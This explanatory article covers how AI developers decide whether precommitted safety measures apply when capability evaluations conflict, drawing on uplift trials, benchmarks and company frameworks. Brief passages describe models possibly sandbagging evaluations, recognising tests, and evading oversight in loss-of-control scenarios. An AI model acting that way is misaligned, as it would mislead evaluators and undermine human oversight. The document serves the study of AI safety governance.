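# Triggering precommitted AI safety measures when capability warning signs conflict

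## What is a precommitted AI safety measure, and when do its warning signs conflict?

A precommitted AI safety measure is a protection that an AI developer or a government promises to put in place if an AI model turns out to have a stated dangerous ability. This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. Developers make such promises early because they cannot determine a model's abilities from its design. They learn much of what a general-purpose model can do by testing it after training.

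The practice is recent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers pledged to write such frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these promises are voluntary, though Anthropic (2026) notes that governments, including those of California and New York, have started to require frontier developers to publish a framework. The documents also change often. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as its current policy.

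### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. Its main example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Someone with the right training could plausibly make certain of these weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. Few people have that training, and very few of them want to use it this way. But an expert might also be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, photographs and video. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser. Karnofsky offered this as a hypothesis and thought the best models of 2024 probably couldn't fill that role.

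The "if" part of the commitment is a capability. Karnofsky considers a malicious person with a college education, no deep experience in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire capability. The more common term is a capability threshold, meaning the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger measures become necessary. The trigger is the condition that brings those measures into force, and it "fires" when the people responsible judge that the condition holds.

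The most direct way to judge that would be to give ordinary people basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive. They can also ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote. Answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that does badly on the questions is therefore unlikely to be a useful adviser, but a good score doesn't show that it would be one.

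As models improve, their results on easy tests stop being reassuring but don't yet prove danger. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) anticipates this problem and proposes limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and base a decision on. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could pass and still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily mean it would raise risk in the real world. But no practical test would remain that could settle the question, so Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

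The "then" part of the example contains two measures. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice out of it. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. Both measures are hard to carry out. In 2024, users could bypass most models' restrictions with the right pattern of dialogue, and nobody knew how to prevent this without making the models refuse nearly everything.

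The last part, the duty to delay, exists because of that difficulty. A developer that cannot yet implement the measures should not deploy the model, or even store it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the capability is close. Many commitments therefore include a buffer, an early-warning threshold that a model is expected to cross before it reaches the dangerous level, so that the developer has time to prepare.

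### Why promise in advance

One reason is lead time. Strong security for model weights can take years of work, and some of the other measures may need new inventions. A developer that expects the capability in two years can plan its hiring and research around that date, while one that waits until the capability has arrived has to choose between leaving the model unprotected and stopping suddenly.

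Another reason is commercial pressure. By the time a model is ready to test, its developer has spent heavily on it and rivals may be about to release their own, so everyone involved has a motive to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. A threshold set in advance makes that evidence harder to dismiss. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns that without thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become "more ad hoc". Anthropic describes its policy as an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and credits it with the filters the company built to block dangerous biological and chemical content. The filters exist, but Anthropic is judging its own policy. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer cautions that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments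 to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

If-then commitments also appeal to people who disagree about the risk, because they can agree to the same text without settling that disagreement. Those who think the dangerous capability is imminent can expect strong measures soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

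This bargain works only as long as both sides can tell whether the condition holds. When the test results are mixed, the person who thought the danger remote will point to the reassuring ones and the person who thought it imminent will point to the worrying ones. They are then back in the dispute that the commitment was supposed to let them skip.

Conflicts between warning signs matter most when the safety measures are difficult to carry out. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments only for risks that need such measures, because a developer can apply easy ones as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible. Karnofsky also looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. A wrong decision in these cases therefore either imposes a difficult measure unnecessarily or leaves a risk of very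 large damage unaddressed.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires but the dangerous capability is absent. In the weapons example, the developer would then delay a harmless model or add filters that also block legitimate biologists. A miss occurs when the capability is present but the trigger does not fire, so the developer releases the expert adviser with ordinary protections.

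Adding a buffer to the threshold reduces misses, but the trigger will sometimes fire before the danger has arrived. Developers can't avoid this tradeoff by waiting for certainty. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, since a different prompt, further training or a new tool might bring out an ability that testers missed. A trigger that fires unless the developer has ruled out the capability beyond all doubt would therefore fire for nearly every advanced model, while one that requires proof of danger would hardly ever fire in time.

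Either error is also hard to learn from afterwards. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help an attacker. A miss can stay hidden for a long time because few people would try to exploit the model.

### Four kinds of conflict

Evidence is mixed when some results indicate that a model has crossed a threshold and others indicate that it has not. This conflict can arise in four ways.

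Two tests of the same capability can give conflicting results. Bengio and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Yet early uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, found little or no effect, and the results were generally not statistically significant. A later trial found that a model helped substantially with tasks chosen to stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. The early trials are weak evidence of safety because they were small, had possibly unrepresentative participants and tested models that soon became outdated. Anthropic reports a similar conflict with its own models, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests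 do not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

Warning signs can also conflict, even when every test is accurate, if a harm requires several capabilities and a model has only some of them. For example, a model may excel at finding software flaws, but Karnofsky points out that an attacker needs far more than a flaw and the code to exploit it. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it or can do so only through extreme sacrifices, also requires several capabilities. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the levels needed for loss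 of control. Having only some of the required capabilities may still be enough to cause harm. Karnofsky allows that a large enough number of very valuable software exploits might overwhelm defenders without the other capabilities.

Sometimes a developer's observations of its current models conflict with its expectations of later ones. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The next day, it declared in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The wording of the commitment determines which statement counts. Cotra (2026),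 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's commitment covers progress that the company either observes or expects.

The remaining kind is a disagreement between the developer and an outside evaluator, as in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Much of the disagreement was over whether to describe that figure as less than two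 or as roughly two, which shows how a numerical threshold can make a small difference of judgement look like a disagreement about whether anything has happened.

### How developers responded in 2025

Developers already routinely face mixed evidence when applying these commitments. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 several developers either announced that a new model had set off an early-warning alert or said they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google DeepMind's first model to set off such an alert for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but released it under stricter protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that more testing would provide that evidence. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking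 as highly capable in biology and chemistry on similar grounds, and called this a "precautionary approach".

All three companies resolved the doubt by adding safeguards, which is some evidence that developers will act without proof, at least when the burden is manageable. Anthropic says that it could put its 2025 measures in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not hold for the measures that more dangerous capabilities would require. It cites a study in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A developer facing that requirement could not add the measure as a precaution, so it would have to stop, perhaps for a long time, on evidence that half of its own experts might find unconvincing. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty about whether its models had crossed a threshold left it with a weak case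 for asking other companies and governments to act as well.

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. When some signs indicate that the dangerous capability has arrived and others indicate that it has not, the practical questions are whether the promised measures should take effect, in full or in part, and who should decide.

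## Why do tests of the same dangerous capability disagree?

Two studies run in 2025 and published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help people with little biology training do work relevant to biological weapons. The studies used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One found that the models more than tripled people's accuracy, while the other found no significant effect. Both results can be right, and the reasons explain much of the mixed evidence that developers face.

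### Tests measure different things

The cheapest test of a dangerous biological ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. On one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists. Experts write the test's questions in technical language, so each question already contains much of what a novice would have to work out before asking it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, added people to the test but kept the work on a computer. They recruited 57 novices, gave them up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and measured their accuracy on eight sets of biology problems. Ten novices came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI models and working with the internet alone. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds and worked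 in only one of the two conditions. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without them, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2 percent.

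*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models with the safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates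 was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is so wide that the models could have cut a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. To get a sharper estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The laboratory trial is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on a computer, but it is compatible with a smaller one.

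Such a gap is plausible because the computer tasks end with a written answer, whereas a novice in the laboratory also has to keep cells free of contamination for weeks and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

Missing hand skills explain only part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that many participants had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But only 29 had both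 the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 percent. Choosing fragments is purely computational, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models.

The same gap appears outside biology. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid gains in METR's latest capability tests on work that a computer can check, and weaker results on work that needs judgement.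 For instance, when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Saturated tests stop giving a clear no

In an essay for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial notes that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. These tests are saturated, meaning models score so high that the results no longer separate safe levels of ability from dangerous ones.

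Evaluators respond by writing harder tests, whose results then conflict with those of the old ones. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next step. The best agent met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark built on raw experimental data, because older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. A model can therefore look expert on a 2024 benchmark and mediocre on a 2026 one, and neither score is enough to determine whether it is dangerous.

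Trials with people don't saturate in the same way, but their results go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of leading biology benchmarks (about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench).

### Weak elicitation hides ability

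Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. If they leave out a tool the model needs, or the model stops too early or formats an answer incorrectly, the score understates what a persistent user could get from the model.

Tests of the same capability can give very different results. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives examples he calls cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. On the same subset of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic noted that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Meta's tests had seemed to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities, but when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, performance on one set of tasks rose from 5 percent to 100 percent.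 Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta's tests were not good evidence of this.

The number of attempts allowed can also change the result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65 percent of the time. The higher figure is the relevant one if a user can easily tell which attempt worked, but the lower figure is closer to what the user would experience if checking an attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

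Uplift trials rely on participants to elicit a model's capabilities, and novices aren't very good at it. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3 percent. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the outcome. Reilly and colleagues found the same weakness in AI agents working without people. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had knowledge they had failed to apply.

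Which score matters depends on the threat. A trial with briefly trained novices estimates what a typical novice would achieve under the same conditions. Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker has six months, enough time to learn to prompt a model well, and others may build tools on top of the model in the meantime. The METR essay gives this as a reason trials may understate real-world ability, though its author thinks the evidence can't yet show whether they understate or overstate it.

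### Models may recognise a test

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform or refuse in a test, which conceals abilities that may appear after release. To sandbag only in some tests, a model needs some way to recognise what kind of test it is in. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) compared 19 tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a research note for METR. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake.

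This is evidence that models can recognise tests, not that they underperform on them, but it is still a reason to trust low scores less. Two tests of the same capability could also disagree because a model might behave differently in an obviously artificial setting than in a realistic one.

### Small samples and uncertain baselines

Some disagreement between tests is only noise. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8 percent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The actual rates were far lower. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison. They later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect, and a 73 percent chance if models had tripled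 them.

Experts had also misjudged how well novices would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 percent. Benchmark scores are hard to translate into a change in risk if even virologists can't predict how novices will do without AI.

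The baseline also depends on what the experimenters give the control group. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight problem sets that Zhang and colleagues used. The exception was a long virology problem, on which the control group scored 58.2 percent and the group with models 53.4 percent. The researchers had handed participants the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that this removed the searching and synthesis with which a model would have helped most. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, so the result on this problem is weak either way.)

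Tests without a control group need baselines too. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, based on how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated these horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the rate of improvement hardly changed, but that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Whether a model crosses a threshold set at a particular time horizon could therefore depend on how the evaluators treated failed attempts.

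Vaccaro and colleagues found small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods in the uplift studies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta published. They recommend that researchers first decide the smallest effect that would worry them, then recruit enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. To claim safety, a company would have to show that the effect is below a limit set in advance, because a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was too small.

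### When measurements and impressions diverge

Companies also ask their own staff how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR tested how reliable such impressions are in a trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, so they typically believed it had made them faster. METR (2025) considered people's poor judgement of their own speed-up a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

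The slowdown result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI (the interval runs from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower), and the new recruits 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). But METR (2026) does not trust these figures, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which the trial required for comparison. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger.

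METR has since tried other methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast and had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot in which everyone had AI but some had a newer model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids asking anyone to give up AI, but it measures the gain from one model to the next and doesn't show how much either adds to unaided work.

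### A success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, unless it simply found the answers. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants came across some of the test questions online, and the researchers stopped using one benchmark early as a result. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor prompts, inexperienced users or too few attempts, or have held back. One good result can therefore overturn a failure, as Meta's cyber tests showed, but a later failure doesn't undo a success.

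But a success proves only the ability that the test measured. Benchmarks show that the models of 2025 knew a great deal of virology, and the laboratory trial does not undermine that. It tested whether such knowledge was enough to get a novice through the work. The result is some evidence against a very large effect but little against a doubling, which the trial would have missed about 64 percent of the time. How far a negative result should lower an estimate of the danger depends on how often a dangerous model would produce the same result. After seeing the trial, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That small adjustment seems about right for a trial of this size.

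### Company reports often leave out the reasoning

Since the same scores can support different conclusions, a developer has to explain how its scores led to its conclusion. In 2025, Stein-Perlman examined the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies mostly did not do this. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, implying that they could not yet do so. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report and was close to saturating the other, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its threshold for biological weapons but mostly did not explain what the thresholds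 on its individual tests meant. When it reported on the Claude 4 models, it also did not mention that it had earlier called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger.

One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that a company could reasonably set its thresholds very high, because current tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, which account for much of the difference between a good score and real usefulness. The laboratory trial later gave this argument some support, since models that beat experts on written tests did little to help novices with lab work. But the commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem, and couldn't see why the company had treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe if the tests reveal so little. Without a stated rule for interpreting the scores, outsiders can't tell whether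 a company set a high threshold for good reasons or raised it after seeing the results.

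## What do current AI safety frameworks say about mixed results?

A developer could answer much of that criticism by publishing a combination rule, which turns several test results into one decision. An any-of rule triggers the safety measures if at least one result is worrying, while an all-of rule requires every result to be worrying. A developer could also promise to act unless it can rule the capability out, set an early-warning threshold and act once a model crosses it, or let a committee decide based on the results.

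Anthropic and OpenAI both use something close to the committee approach, while Google DeepMind adds an early-warning threshold. None of the three has promised to act after a particular number of positive tests. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, they added safeguards when the evidence was mixed, although their frameworks often didn't require them to.

### Anthropic asks for an argument

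Anthropic originally relied on tests chosen in advance. It dropped them in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from every capability threshold. With mixed evidence, they would usually be unable to make this case, since one credible worrying result weakens any argument that the model is far from the threshold.

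Version 3.4, from July 2026, has no such clear default. Its four thresholds concern help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report, in which it sets out the evidence and discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, see the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if a comparison with the risk from other developers' models is a major part of the case for going ahead.

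The standard of evidence differs between thresholds. The sabotage threshold covers systems for which serious sabotage is "plausible", so unresolved doubt can be enough to cross it. The weapons thresholds cover systems that have the ability to help, and Anthropic doesn't state how sure it must be that a system has this ability. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

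For known weapons, this gap matters less than it used to. Anthropic plans to keep or improve the safeguards it introduced in 2025, regardless of new test results. Mixed results could still matter for novel weapons, where the company would extend those safeguards to more kinds of use.

### OpenAI combines preset scores with judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can decide that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial.

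If a model doesn't cross the cutoff on any automated test, OpenAI's framework allows the panel to conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The framework has no equivalent instruction for a model that crosses some cutoffs but not others. OpenAI writes only that the decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are.

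Some of OpenAI's thresholds can be met by either of two abilities. For example, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. But the threshold doesn't specify how much evidence OpenAI needs before concluding that a model has one of these abilities.

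The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. Company leadership also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this, so who prepares the evidence is in dispute.

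OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, comes closer to stating a rule-out standard. It reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they were. OpenAI offers this as an example of a safety margin, so it isn't quite a promise to do the same next time. The company also recognises that some tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it, which is a good reason not to give every positive result the same weight.

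### Google DeepMind uses early-warning alerts

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes version 3.0 of the company's framework, which defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the first level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". No benchmark measures expected harm directly, so the company has to infer it from tests that measure other things.

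The alerts are a way to manage that gap. A model is expected to sometimes trigger one while it is still unclear whether the model has reached the critical level. Judgement is still needed after an alert, because the definition does not specify how much added harm counts or which results would demonstrate it.

Other companies place the burden of proof differently. METR quotes Amazon's commitment to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that wording would not require safeguards when results are mixed. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most developers do. Outsiders can check a fixed score more easily than a judgement, but a trigger based on one benchmark has that benchmark's weaknesses, including saturation.

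### The law requires a method but does not choose one

California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both have provisions on thresholds, which METR reproduces, but neither provision specifies what a developer should do when some results are above a threshold and others are below it. The California law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. The EU code goes a little further. Under Measure 4.1, developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

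The duty to comply means that a framework's wording has legal consequences. If a developer publishes a promise to act when any of five named tests crosses its threshold, a regulator could establish fairly easily whether the developer had broken it. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise to exercise holistic judgement, so the law may give developers a reason to keep their triggers vague.

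OpenAI wrote its governance framework for both regimes, and the text suggests that the regimes have changed little on this point. The framework's upper two tiers for cyber and biological risk reuse the descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word, and the final decision is again a holistic judgement. The size of the harm did change. The 2025 framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI now also has to consider incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but it uses essentially the same capability thresholds for them.

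### In 2025, doubt was enough

In May 2025 Anthropic activated a group of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4 without finding that the model required them. The rule in force at the time required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough from the threshold for weapons assistance. It could not, so the stronger protections applied by default. They included classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for the model's weights.

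On 14 May, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, according to the changelog in its current policy. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a technique that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company needed to meet it. A commitment can weaken in this way even if its trigger fires as promised.

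OpenAI reached a similar result under a different rule. In June 2025 it warned that its upcoming models might reach the High level in biology, and in July it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Bengio and colleagues recorded that OpenAI did this as a precaution, without proof. OpenAI's April framework didn't require it to treat doubt this way, but the reference to holistic judgement allowed it to.

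OpenAI then extended the approach to hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with hidden targets, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

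Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the mildest of these decisions, because the company said only that the model might be near the critical level for chemical and biological weapons. All three companies acted on suspicion, but they labeled it differently. Anthropic activated a full set of safeguards without deciding whether its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI gave its model the same rating it would have given one with proven ability. Google DeepMind treated reaching the alert as distinct from reaching the critical level. Someone who compared only the labels could easily conclude that OpenAI's model was the most dangerous of the three, but the labels differed mostly because the companies' rules did.

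### How OpenAI counted the biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since published a fuller example of how it handles mixed results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, describes four tests for the High level in biology. The thresholds for three of them come from the scores of individual experts. The threshold for the fourth, the tacit knowledge test, is the score of the experts' most common answers.

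| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column gives an upper bound on each score by counting every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so the ordinary score can understate what a model knows. Astra crossed three of the four thresholds by the upper bound, but only two by its ordinary scores. The difference comes from the tacit knowledge test, where Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. It would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to ten of those 16.

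OpenAI also suspects that the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols are saturated, and may retire both. Without them, Astra is above one remaining threshold and below the other. An any-of rule would trigger under each of these counts, an all-of rule under none, and a majority rule only under the count OpenAI used. How OpenAI scores refusals and which tests it keeps can therefore matter as much as the combination rule.

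OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and noted that it might revise this decision after laboratory trials. This seems right, because the virology result was well above its threshold even without the adjustment. The safeguards also already existed, so a false alarm would have done little harm.

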